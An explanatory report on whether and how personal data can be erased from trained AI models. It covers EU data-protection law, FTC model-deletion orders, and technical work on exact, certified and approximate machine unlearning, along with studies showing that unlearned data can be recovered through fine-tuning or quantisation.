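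These settings work much like an objection for which the user needs no reason. When a user changes them matters more than how they are worded. Switching training off before the first conversation gives the user nearly everything they want, but after a year their conversations may already have been used to train several models. The settings also cover only the account holder's choice, so if a friend pastes the sitter's medical history into a chatbot, the friend's setting determines whether the provider may train on it.

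The EDPB suggests measures that developers could adopt voluntarily. They could wait between collecting data and training on them, so that people have time to object. They could also honour erasure requests that do not meet the conditions of Article 17, and let people report personal data that a model has memorised. For people who know about the collection, a waiting period would be the most useful of these measures, because they could object before training, when deletion still works.

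### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon add an article to the GDPR that expressly allows companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, the legal basis developers usually rely on. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The member states still opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on 21 October to include such an article.

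This is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions must negotiate. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. Campaigners object to what they call a blanket permission for AI training. In *AI*, a statement on the member states' decision, noyb complains of "massive loopholes for AI".

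The change to the legal basis may matter less to the sitter than the safeguards attached to it, because most developers already rely on legitimate interest. The Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right to object, which would let the sitter object without explaining their situation or waiting while the developer weighs its own interests. If the final law confirms the legal basis but drops that right, it will give developers certainty without helping the sitter. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. That position would leave the dispute about weights unresolved.

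### Orders to delete a model

The strongest remedy is to destroy the model. The EDPB confirms that European regulators can order this when a company has trained a model unlawfully, if erasing part of the dataset is not possible and the order is proportionate. The best-known examples come from the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has included deletion of models in settlements with companies:

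| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts | Those photos, face data collected without consent, and models developed with users' photos or face data |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
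| Rite Aid (2023) | Face recognition in its pharmacies wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms developed with them |

These orders are based on the principle that a company should not keep what it gained from breaking the law. Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep the product it had used them to develop. But the orders covered specialised systems, and the companies had agreed to the terms. Nobody has yet tested whether a court would uphold such an order against a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users. The orders also responded to the companies' treatment of large groups of people, not to one person withdrawing consent.

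In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. In June 2025 the judge held that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to delete or retrain any model, and the authors had little basis for demanding the models because the judge had ruled the training lawful. The settlement, despite its size, is therefore poor evidence that a developer can be made to remove a book from a model's weights.

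### Copies and derived models

An order to delete a model binds the company it names, but others may hold copies. Rite Aid had to instruct third parties to delete the images and the algorithms built on them. That can work with known business partners, but a developer that has published its model's weights may know only how many people downloaded them.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Under Article 17, a company that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform others who are using them, considering the available technology and the cost. For a model with public weights, that might mean a notice on the download page and a message to registered users. The GDPR does not cover people who run the model for purely private purposes, and a company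 with no connection to the EU can usually ignore the notice.

Companies that use somebody else's model in Europe have duties of their own, and the EDPB expects them to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, particularly whether a regulator or court has found that it did. After a published ruling, they could no longer claim not to have known. This is probably the best way to enforce the law once a model's weights have been downloaded, because the regulator does not need a list of everyone who has them. It still has to find out who is running the model and show that the weights contain personal data. On the Hamburg view, the regulator could not act against these companies, because a developer's violation during training does not affect anyone else's use of the model.

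A fine-tuned version can inherit personal data from the original weights. Further training might make the data easier or harder to extract. Under the Board's test, a regulator would have to examine the new version separately instead of assuming it has the same status as the original.

The connection to the original data is less direct when a company trains a second model on the first one's outputs, a practice called distillation. The second model never receives the original dataset, so it could learn about the sitter from the first model only if that model produced the sitter's name or face during distillation. In that case, the information could pass into the second model's weights and would remain there after the first model was erased. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with users' face data. A regulator could argue that similar wording includes a distilled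 model, but it would need a record of where the second model's training data came from.

### What one person can require

Article 17 contains no exception for cost, so if the sitter has a right to erasure and the weights contain their data, it requires the developer to erase those data, however expensive that is. Cost appears only in the duties to inform other companies. Regulators, however, must act proportionately when they choose a sanction. The EDPB lists as factors the risk to the people affected, the gravity of the violation, the volume of personal data, and the technical and financial feasibility of the measure. Regulators may also consider whether the developer could remedy the violation by retraining the model.

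By these criteria, a regulator could easily justify deleting a small model fine-tuned to produce fake pictures of the sitter, because the harm is serious and the model has little other use. It would be much harder to justify ordering a company to destroy a general-purpose model because it has memorised the sitter's old address, when removing the address from the dataset and blocking it in outputs would prevent most of the harm. Deletion would be easier to justify if the company had trained the model on millions of people's data without a legal basis, even if each of them suffered little.

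Regulators have already accepted substitutes for fully correcting or deleting personal data. In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority let ChatGPT return after a temporary ban. It had asked OpenAI to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. Under the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines, developers who unintentionally collect sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, despite precautions must delete the data from their datasets as soon as they identify it. They must also prevent the model from revealing it, for example with output filters. The Board mentions machine unlearning, which is meant to remove particular data from a trained model, as a possible later alternative to filters or retraining if it can guarantee deletion.

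Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the Board with recognising that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned, but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements accordingly. The criticism is fair, because the Board accepts filters in one narrow situation but does not say in its guidelines whether they would satisfy an ordinary erasure request, such as one about an old address.

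Filters also have practical faults. In 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about him. Later that year ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", and OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. A filter that recognises the sitter by name will affect everyone with the same name, and the developer has to keep the name on file to run the filter.

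Correction can fail in a similar way. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then the chatbot could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. The new answers reduced the harm to Holmen, but they didn't prove that OpenAI had erased the information.

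A regulator could combine these measures with a deadline. The developer would erase the portrait from its datasets at once, filter the outputs of the current model, and leave the sitter out of the training data for its next model. Since large developers replace their models often, this would cost far less than immediate retraining. It would give the sitter less than the wording of Article 17 provides, and it would not affect weights the developer has already published.

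## Exact and certified unlearning

The European Data Protection Board wants machine unlearning to guarantee deletion, and computer scientists have defined two such guarantees. Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally have come from retraining without the deleted data, and certified unlearning produces one within a proven distance of such a model. Both work for small or simple models. Cianfarani and Cohen write in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment.

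### What counts as removal

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset D, and the sitter asks the developer to remove the portrait and its caption. These two items form the forget set F, and the rest of D is the retain set. The developer can comply by deleting F and retraining from scratch. The resulting model, called the retrained reference model, cannot have learned anything from F.

An unlearning method should achieve the same with less work, but comparing its weights with those of one retrained model is a poor test. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare distributions, meaning all the models a procedure might produce and the probability of each:

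```
U(A(D), D, F)   has the same distribution as   A(D without F)
```

As before, A stands for training and A(D) for the model trained on D. U is the unlearning method, which may use both the old model and the data. If the distributions are equal, an unlearned model is exactly as likely as a retrained one to have any given property, such as producing the sitter's surname when given the first name.

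The guarantee therefore covers a procedure, not a particular file of weights. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that training on the same data can produce different weights, and training on different data can produce the same weights. The sitter therefore has to trust that the developer ran the procedure.

### SISA training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), an exact method that takes less computation. The developer must prepare for deletions before training, by dividing the data at random into shards and each shard into slices. The developer then trains a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each new slice. When somebody uses the system, the software aggregates the answers of all the models, for instance by majority vote.

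With 20 shards, the portrait is in a single shard holding 5% of the data, and the other 19 models were never trained on it. The developer returns to the last checkpoint saved before the slice containing the portrait and retrains that shard's model from there. With 50 slices per shard, this takes on average about two thirds of the shard's training, or 3.4% of the original total.

The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Each shard has a 95% chance of escaping a random request, so the expected share of shards that K requests affect is 1 − 0.95^K:

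| Deletion requests | Shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |
| 60 | 95.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A developer that handled 100 requests one by one, without using slices, would do even worse, because it would retrain on 5% of the data 100 times, the equivalent of five times the whole dataset. Processing requests in batches would reduce the retraining, but people would have to wait longer for their requests to be handled.

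Bourtoule and colleagues found that the gains end at about three requests per shard. They considered this acceptable because they expected requests for only about one item in a million, based on Google's experience with the right to be forgotten. But the gains depend on the number of requests, not on their share of the data. One in a million of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs would be 5,850 requests, enough to affect all 20 shards many times over.

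More shards would help, but each model would learn from less data. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA processed eight requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories, SISA processed 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and its five best guesses included the right category 19.45 percentage points less often. Each of the 20 models learned from only about 64 pictures per category.

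The loss was much smaller when each shard's training started from a model already trained on public data. In a test with ten shards, the same measure fell by less than one point. But SISA cannot remove anything from that starting model, and a portrait scraped from the web would most likely be there.

A developer that can predict who will ask for deletion can put those people's data into a few small shards. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance authors who vote to withdraw together. If all their books were in one shard, the developer would have to retrain only that shard's model. In a simulation by Bourtoule and colleagues, grouping data by the likelihood of a deletion request reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one point.

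For language models, SISA also takes a lot of computing power to run. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that every answer requires the outputs of all the shards' models, so a chatbot with 20 shards would have to run 20 language models to produce each word.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow the two distributions to differ slightly, within a fixed limit. A removal method M meets their standard for an item x if both of these inequalities hold:

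```
Pr[M(A(D), D, x) in T]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[A(D without x) in T] + δ
Pr[A(D without x) in T]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[M(A(D), D, x) in T] + δ
```

T can be any set of models, such as those that complete the sitter's surname. Pr is the probability that the procedure produces a model in that set. The number e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is an allowance for rare cases in which the ratio exceeds that limit. If ε and δ are both zero, the removal is exact. In several experiments, Guo and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.0001. With those values, if 1% of retrained models would complete the surname, at most 2.73% of the models produced by removal may do so.

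Getting the new weights close to those of a retrained model isn't enough. Suppose a simple model has one weight for each person, which is exactly zero unless the training data include that person. If a method reduces the sitter's weight to 0.001, the weights are very close to those of a retrained model, but anyone who reads them can still tell that the sitter was in the data.

Guo and colleagues' own method is for linear models, which multiply each feature of an item by a weight and add up the results. Training minimises the loss, a measure of the model's errors. With a penalty on large weights, the loss of such a model is convex. It has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point, w*, and training finds that point. Removing x changes the bowl slightly, and a single calculation called a Newton step estimates where the new lowest point lies:

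```
w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ
```

Δ is the gradient of x's share of the loss at w*, which measures how strongly x pulled on each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction once x is removed. Multiplying Δ by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts this pull into a distance, because the same pull moves the minimum further where the loss is flatter.

For least-squares regression, which fits a line to data, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step lands exactly on the new lowest point. For logistic regression, a common method of sorting items into two classes, the curvature varies and the step misses slightly. The remaining error could reveal something about x, so the developer tilts the bowl in a random direction before training. An observer then can't tell the error from the tilt. The possible error grows with each removal, and the developer must retrain once the tilt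 is too small to hide it. A larger tilt allows more removals but makes the model less accurate.

In a test on a million photographs of different scenes, the method allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining was needed, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. But the linear model was only the last stage of the system. A neural network trained on a billion Instagram pictures first turned each photograph into features, and the method removed nothing from that network.

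### Differential privacy and its unit

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record during training, before anyone asks for deletion. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any set of resulting models only within bounds set by ε and δ. The trained model is therefore already as close to one retrained without a given record as certified removal requires, so the developer can fulfill a request to remove one record without changing the model.

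Bourtoule and colleagues object that the record still has some influence. Only ε = 0 would eliminate that influence, and then the model could learn nothing from its data. If erasure requires no influence at all, the objection also means that certified removal is not erasure. The objection is weaker under the Board's test for anonymity, which allows an "insignificant" likelihood of extraction.

A more practical difficulty is that the guarantee covers only one record. For k records, the basic calculation replaces e^ε with e^(kε). Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion weights, with differential privacy throughout, keeping ε to at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. For one sequence, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 7.4. For ten, the factor is about 485 million, which offers no meaningful protection. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills nearly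 100 sequences. The training data also repeated some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) mentions tighter calculations for the usual training method. It also describes user-level privacy, which treats all of one person's text as a single unit. To use it, the developer would have to know who wrote each document, and scraped web data often don't include this information.

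Even protecting single sequences makes a model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a test of trivia questions, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Google model of similar size. Its developers say it performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. They found no memorised passages when they tested about a million samples of its training data, whereas every earlier model in the family had memorised some. VaultGemma may therefore protect more than the proof guarantees, but the test is the only evidence of protection for an author with a hundred sequences in the data.

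### Requests that depend on the published model

People often ask for deletion because of something a model has revealed about them. SISA's guarantee does not cover this case, because it holds only if requests are independent of the random division into shards. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset that contains every item twice to show the problem.

Each item appears twice in the training data. The developer divides the copies at random among three shards, and each shard's model memorises the labels of its own items. The system gives the right label only if two of the three models have memorised it, which happens when an item's two copies are in different shards, as they are for about two thirds of the items. If the owners of exactly these items notice the correct answers and ask for deletion, each remaining item has both copies in one shard, so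 the system gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would divide the remaining copies at random again and get about two thirds of the items right.

The deleted items are gone from every shard, but the way the remaining data are divided still reflects who asked for deletion. Gupta and colleagues found similar traces in image classifiers whose models were public. They propose adding noise to hide the division into shards, in effect applying differential privacy to the developer's random choices. They admit their proof needs too much noise for most realistic uses, though modest amounts stopped their own attack.

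Other people's deletion requests can also expose someone who made none. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, a company lets people test a model and request deletions before it publishes the weights. Bob finds nothing about himself and makes no request. After the company removes other people's data, the published model reproduces Bob's personal information, and he can no longer do anything about it. The example has some experimental support in work they cite by Carlini and colleagues, who removed the items most vulnerable to membership inference (a test of whether an item was in the training data) and found that other items became more vulnerable.

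### Large neural networks

The Newton step relies on the loss being shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. A neural network's loss is non-convex, with many valleys. Training without the portrait might have ended in a different valley, and the slope and curvature at the bottom of the current one aren't enough to tell which. The calculation is also too large, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or a billion billion for a model with a billion weights.

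One adaptation of the step, described in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026), adds a constant to the curvature to keep the calculation stable. But according to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), its guarantee requires knowing the curvature at the best possible model. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) improves the theory, but its working example is still a linear model. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes the main remaining challenge as determining whether such assumptions hold for widely used models, including transformers, the networks behind chatbots.

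Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the shape of the loss. In one version of their method, the developer scales the weights down to a fixed maximum size and continues training on the retain set, limiting the size of each step and adding random noise. The noise gradually hides the starting weights until the ε and δ bound holds. The proof applies to any neural network, but the method adds noise to every weight, so for the same settings the total disturbance grows with model size. The continued training has to repair this damage.

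Exact removal has been done on models with billions of weights, though without saving much work. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, continued the training of existing language models and recorded the order of the examples, the random choices and the size of each step. To delete an item, the software loads the last checkpoint from before the item first appeared and repeats all later steps, replacing the item with a blank that has no effect. When it removed a random 5% of the examples from a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched the one from a separate run without those examples.

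The repetition took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. Replay must start before the earliest deleted item, so deleting one item at a random position requires repeating half the training on average, and deleting 20 requires repeating 95%. The experiments ran on single graphics cards and covered only the continued training. The method works only if the developer kept these records, and it would save little if requests were spread throughout the data.

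*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that even partial retraining is too expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Some researchers therefore keep data in separate modules from the start, while others give up the guarantee and adjust the finished model until it passes tests.

### What exact removal leaves

Exact unlearning removes only the influence of the items in the forget set. If the sitter requests deletion of the portrait on the photographer's site but misses a repost, a model retrained on data that includes the repost still satisfies the definition. The retrained models of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues could still complete deleted passages because near-copies remained in the training data. When a novelist withdraws her book, the sentences quoted in reviews remain, and the reviewers may want their articles to stay in.

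Facts are even harder to remove. If a newspaper printed the sitter's date of birth, the model can learn it from the newspaper. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fact may come from training records nobody can identify. The developer then does not know which records to leave out, so it cannot train a reference model without the fact.

Removing data from a model can also expose that data. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) extracted deleted text by comparing the original language model with one retrained without the data. If a developer publishes new weights after a deletion request, anyone who kept the old weights can try the same attack.

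## Approximate unlearning in large models

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model until its outputs no longer seem to reflect the forget set. This takes far less computation than retraining, because the work grows with the size of the forget set rather than the whole training dataset. But there is no proof that the adjusted model matches one trained without that data. Developers have to rely on tests, and researchers have repeatedly recovered information from models that had passed them.

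### What each method changes

The simplest approach, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is high when the model finds the correct text improbable. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set F, usually with a second term that protects the retain set R:

```
minimise over w:   − L(F, w) + L(R, w)
```

Here w is the model's weights and L is the average loss on a set of examples. Because of the minus sign, minimising the first term makes the text in F less and less probable. The second term is ordinary training on R, which keeps the model from forgetting everything else. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) also tried a version whose second term penalises changes in the model's predictions on R.

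The loss has no upper limit, so the first term keeps changing the model long after it has stopped producing the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result "catastrophic collapse" in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). When asked about an author's plans, one of Maini and colleagues' models began a sentence and then repeated the word "running". A developer can stop before this happens, but the right moment varies by case.

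Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with one that levels off:

```
minimise over w:   (2/β) · average over F of  log( 1 + ( P(y|x) / P₀(y|x) )^β )
```

P(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to question x, and P₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. Their ratio starts at 1. As the answer becomes less likely, the ratio and the logarithm both approach zero, so making the answer even less likely barely changes the logarithm. β determines how early this happens. At β = 0.1, once each token of a 50-token answer has become 2.5 times less likely, that example's gradient is only about 2% as large as it would be under gradient ascent. Developers can add the same retain term as before.

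Other methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to shift these numbers in a random direction when it processes text from the forget set, and to keep them close to their original values for other text.

Developers can also edit the weights by simple arithmetic. They train a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy overfits, then subtract the resulting change in each weight from the original model. This method, known as task vectors, should weaken the original model's knowledge of the forget set.

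A developer can also train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, though Zhang and colleagues observed that such models often give the same answer to questions about common knowledge. Or the developer can leave the weights unchanged and either instruct the model to refuse or check each answer with a filter, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter.

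Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, class all these methods as suppression, including those that change the weights. They define removal as retraining without the data, or using a method with a proven relation to retraining. Suppression only makes certain outputs less likely. Because the distinction is about what a method guarantees, a suppression method might still destroy the information in a particular model, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how often this happens.

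### TOFU and its invented authors

A retrained reference model is too expensive to make for a large model trained on the web. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using invented data. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned already trained language models on all 4,000 pairs. Since these authors appear nowhere else, a copy fine-tuned without some of them is a true reference for a model that has forgotten them, and making that copy takes little computing. The benchmark tests how well a method removes two, ten or twenty authors.

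To score a method, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers and to a reworded correct answer for each question about the removed authors. A statistical test then checks whether the results differ from the reference model's. The score, called forget quality, is the test's p-value. Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success, because the test cannot then reliably tell the two models apart. This standard is lenient because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none, and the test uses only 40 questions when a method removes two authors.

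When the TOFU benchmark appeared in January 2024, none of four basic methods scored above 0.01 for removing two authors from Llama 2. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues passed 0.05 for twenty authors using NPO with a retain term, and a heavier retain term let them pass it for 90% of the benchmark's authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a nearly perfect 0.99 for two authors.

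When Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent with a retain term to remove ten invented authors from a model, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors suffered less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. If this holds for real requests, removing one person from a model will mostly damage what it knows about similar people.

### MUSE and its real texts

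*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning against six criteria, using models trained on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, which they had not seen before. The data owner wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal through membership inference that it was in the training data. The company that runs the model wants it to keep its other knowledge, and wants the method to handle large forget sets and successive requests.

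This table shows results for the news articles. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text.

| Model | Wording of forgotten articles | Facts from forgotten articles | Facts from retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
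| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

A good method should match the reference model, which scores above zero on the forgotten articles because it can guess some words and facts. No method matches it in all three columns. Gradient ascent alone destroyed the model, and with a retain term the model still lost half the facts it was supposed to keep. NPO removed the wording but left most of the facts, which might satisfy a newspaper worried about copying but not a person named in the article. Task vectors changed almost nothing.

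A score far below the reference is also a fault, because an unnaturally low probability for a text reveals that somebody tried to remove it from the model. Models lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep when the researchers enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and also when they made four unlearning requests in sequence. A large developer would face both large forget sets and repeated requests. Lee and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the methods were not ready for real use.

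### What later tests found

Newer work has focused as much on measuring unlearning as on the methods themselves. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put TOFU, MUSE and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge into one framework and compared eight methods. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, ranked first, although they note weaknesses in their ranking procedure.

Dorna and colleagues also trained 30 models that had learned a set of TOFU facts and 30 that had not, then checked whether each metric could tell the two groups apart. Text overlap, the kind of metric used in the table above, scored 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Overlap can mislead because a model can produce many of the words in the right answer without having learned the fact, or express a learned fact in different words. They also cite a study in which rewording the questions raised unlearned models' scores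 as much as tenfold.

Other benchmarks are harder. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes several, including RWKU, which requires a model to forget real-world knowledge without a forget set or a retain set, and Eval-DU, which checks whether a deleted fact still follows from facts that remain. *GONE* (2026) uses linked facts from databases such as Wikidata and includes questions that take several steps to answer. Testing for such inferences matters for personal data because a model that no longer names the sitter's employer could still reveal it by naming the sitter's colleagues and their workplace.

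Some researchers look inside the model instead of at its answers. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) transfer internal activity between models to locate the layers that hold a fact, then measure how much of the fact unlearning has erased there. Their metric was the most reliable in a comparison across 150 unlearned models and 20 metrics, and they report that output-based metrics miss knowledge that is still recoverable.

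*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the forgotten TOFU data remains in the internal representations. For a Llama model, the worst of five methods left 0.41 bits and the best left 0.08, compared with 0.002 in a retrained model. NPO and especially RMU left less than the methods based on gradient ascent. So the newer methods remove some of the information as well as suppressing the answer, though by this measure even the best result left 40 times as much as the retrained model.

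Such audits need access to the weights, and those that compare against a reference model also need someone to train it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns against treating their results as deletion certificates or training targets, and recommends checking them against attempts to recover the data.

### Recovery by further training

Further training can restore text that a model was supposed to have unlearned. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models a little further on loosely related material. After training on general encyclopaedia information about Harry Potter, a model reproduced memorised passages from the novels. An encyclopaedia does not supply long passages of a novel word for word, so the wording must have remained in the weights.

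Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter test. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then asked about other lost facts that nobody could guess from the first ones. On these other facts, the models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The fine-tuning data did not contain the answers, so the models had still been storing them.

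Deeb and Roger also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when a model learned the facts in a separate round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in its main training. TOFU and MUSE both use fine-tuning to put the data into the model, so their results may overstate how well unlearning works on scraped web pages, which normally enter a model during its main training.

In more recent research, some unlearning has proved easier to reverse and some harder. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites work from the same year in which a single step of fine-tuning restored forgotten knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that shared sentence structure contributes more than a shared topic to the recovery of forgotten text. Varying the sentence patterns in the forget set before unlearning consistently reduced the recovery and did less damage to the model. This improvement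 protects against one route to recovery, but a developer can't know which others people will find.

### Recovery by compression

People can also recover forgotten text without trying to. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and many people who run downloaded models use it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantised models that had unlearned the MUSE texts by gradient ascent or NPO. When the unlearning methods were designed to preserve the model's other knowledge, the models retained on average 21% of what they should have forgotten before quantisation, and 83% after quantisation to four bits per weight.

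In one case, quantising an unlearned model raised its overlap with the text of the Harry Potter novels from 13.0 to 75.6. The retrained reference model scored 14.3 before quantisation and 13.6 after it, so quantisation undoes the unlearning rather than creating the text.

Four-bit quantisation can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With four bits, the available values are 25 apart, and any weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 7, both values round to zero and the change is lost. With eight bits, the available values are about 1.6 apart, so 3 and 7 remain different, and in the experiments 8-bit quantisation had little effect. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. MUSE's adjustments were about a thirtieth of the size used at the peak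 of training for a comparable Llama 3 model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore tried larger adjustments, limited to the parts of the model that respond most strongly to the forget set. With NPO and a retain term, this cut the overlap with the novels, measured after quantisation, from 66.0 to zero. But the model's score on knowledge about the series that it should have kept fell from 53.2 to 43.2. When they combined the larger adjustments with gradient ascent, the model's score on a trivia test dropped to zero. The results also depended heavily on the settings.

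Not every test shows the effect. Dorna and colleagues quantised unlearned TOFU models and saw no distinctive jump in text overlap. This result is consistent with the rounding explanation, since the damage depends on how far unlearning moved the weights, but it means the 83% is not a general rate.

Recovery matters more when the weights are public, because anyone can then quantise or fine-tune the model. A person using a chatbot on a company's servers can't quantise the model, and can fine-tune it only if the company offers that service. Quantisation is routine, so a downloadable model that outputs the sitter's name again after quantisation would be hard to defend as anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's test.

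### Distilling an unlearned model

Even a perfect match with the reference model's answers would not prove that a model had unlearned the data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights had kept something that its outputs did not show.

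A model with fresh random weights, trained to imitate the same reference, relearned Korean about as slowly as the reference itself. This suggests a remedy in which the developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one. The fresh model has no old weights in which the knowledge could survive, and it learns only from the suppressed model's outputs. In the researchers' tests on Korean and on multiplication and division, this method made the unwanted ability much harder to restore, in some cases nearly as hard as if the model had never learned it.

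Training a new model takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also developed a less demanding version that partly scrambles the old weights with random noise and then repairs the model by imitation. More noise gives better protection but requires a longer repair. At its strongest setting, this version matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

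This is the best result so far for removing knowledge without full retraining, but it suits a different problem from the photographer's. It saves a great deal of labelling for someone who wants to remove a whole language or a dangerous skill. When the request is to delete one portrait, the developer already knows which item to leave out, so the only saving is 20% to 40% of the cost of retraining. The remaining cost is still far too high for one request. A company that distils its models anyway, to make them cheaper to run, could add unlearning at little extra cost.

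The experiments also do not show how well the method removes a single record, since Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data. As with any distillation, whatever the first model still reveals about the sitter can pass into the new weights. A test on a more realistic model with two billion weights, using a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, gave weaker results. Recovering the knowledge became harder, but the general knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained too little, since they used only a tiny fraction of the original amount of data.

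### What deleting one portrait would achieve

Even perfectly removing people's data from a model might not give them what they want. Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data, suppressing outputs and satisfying a law are different aims, and that achieving one does not guarantee the others.

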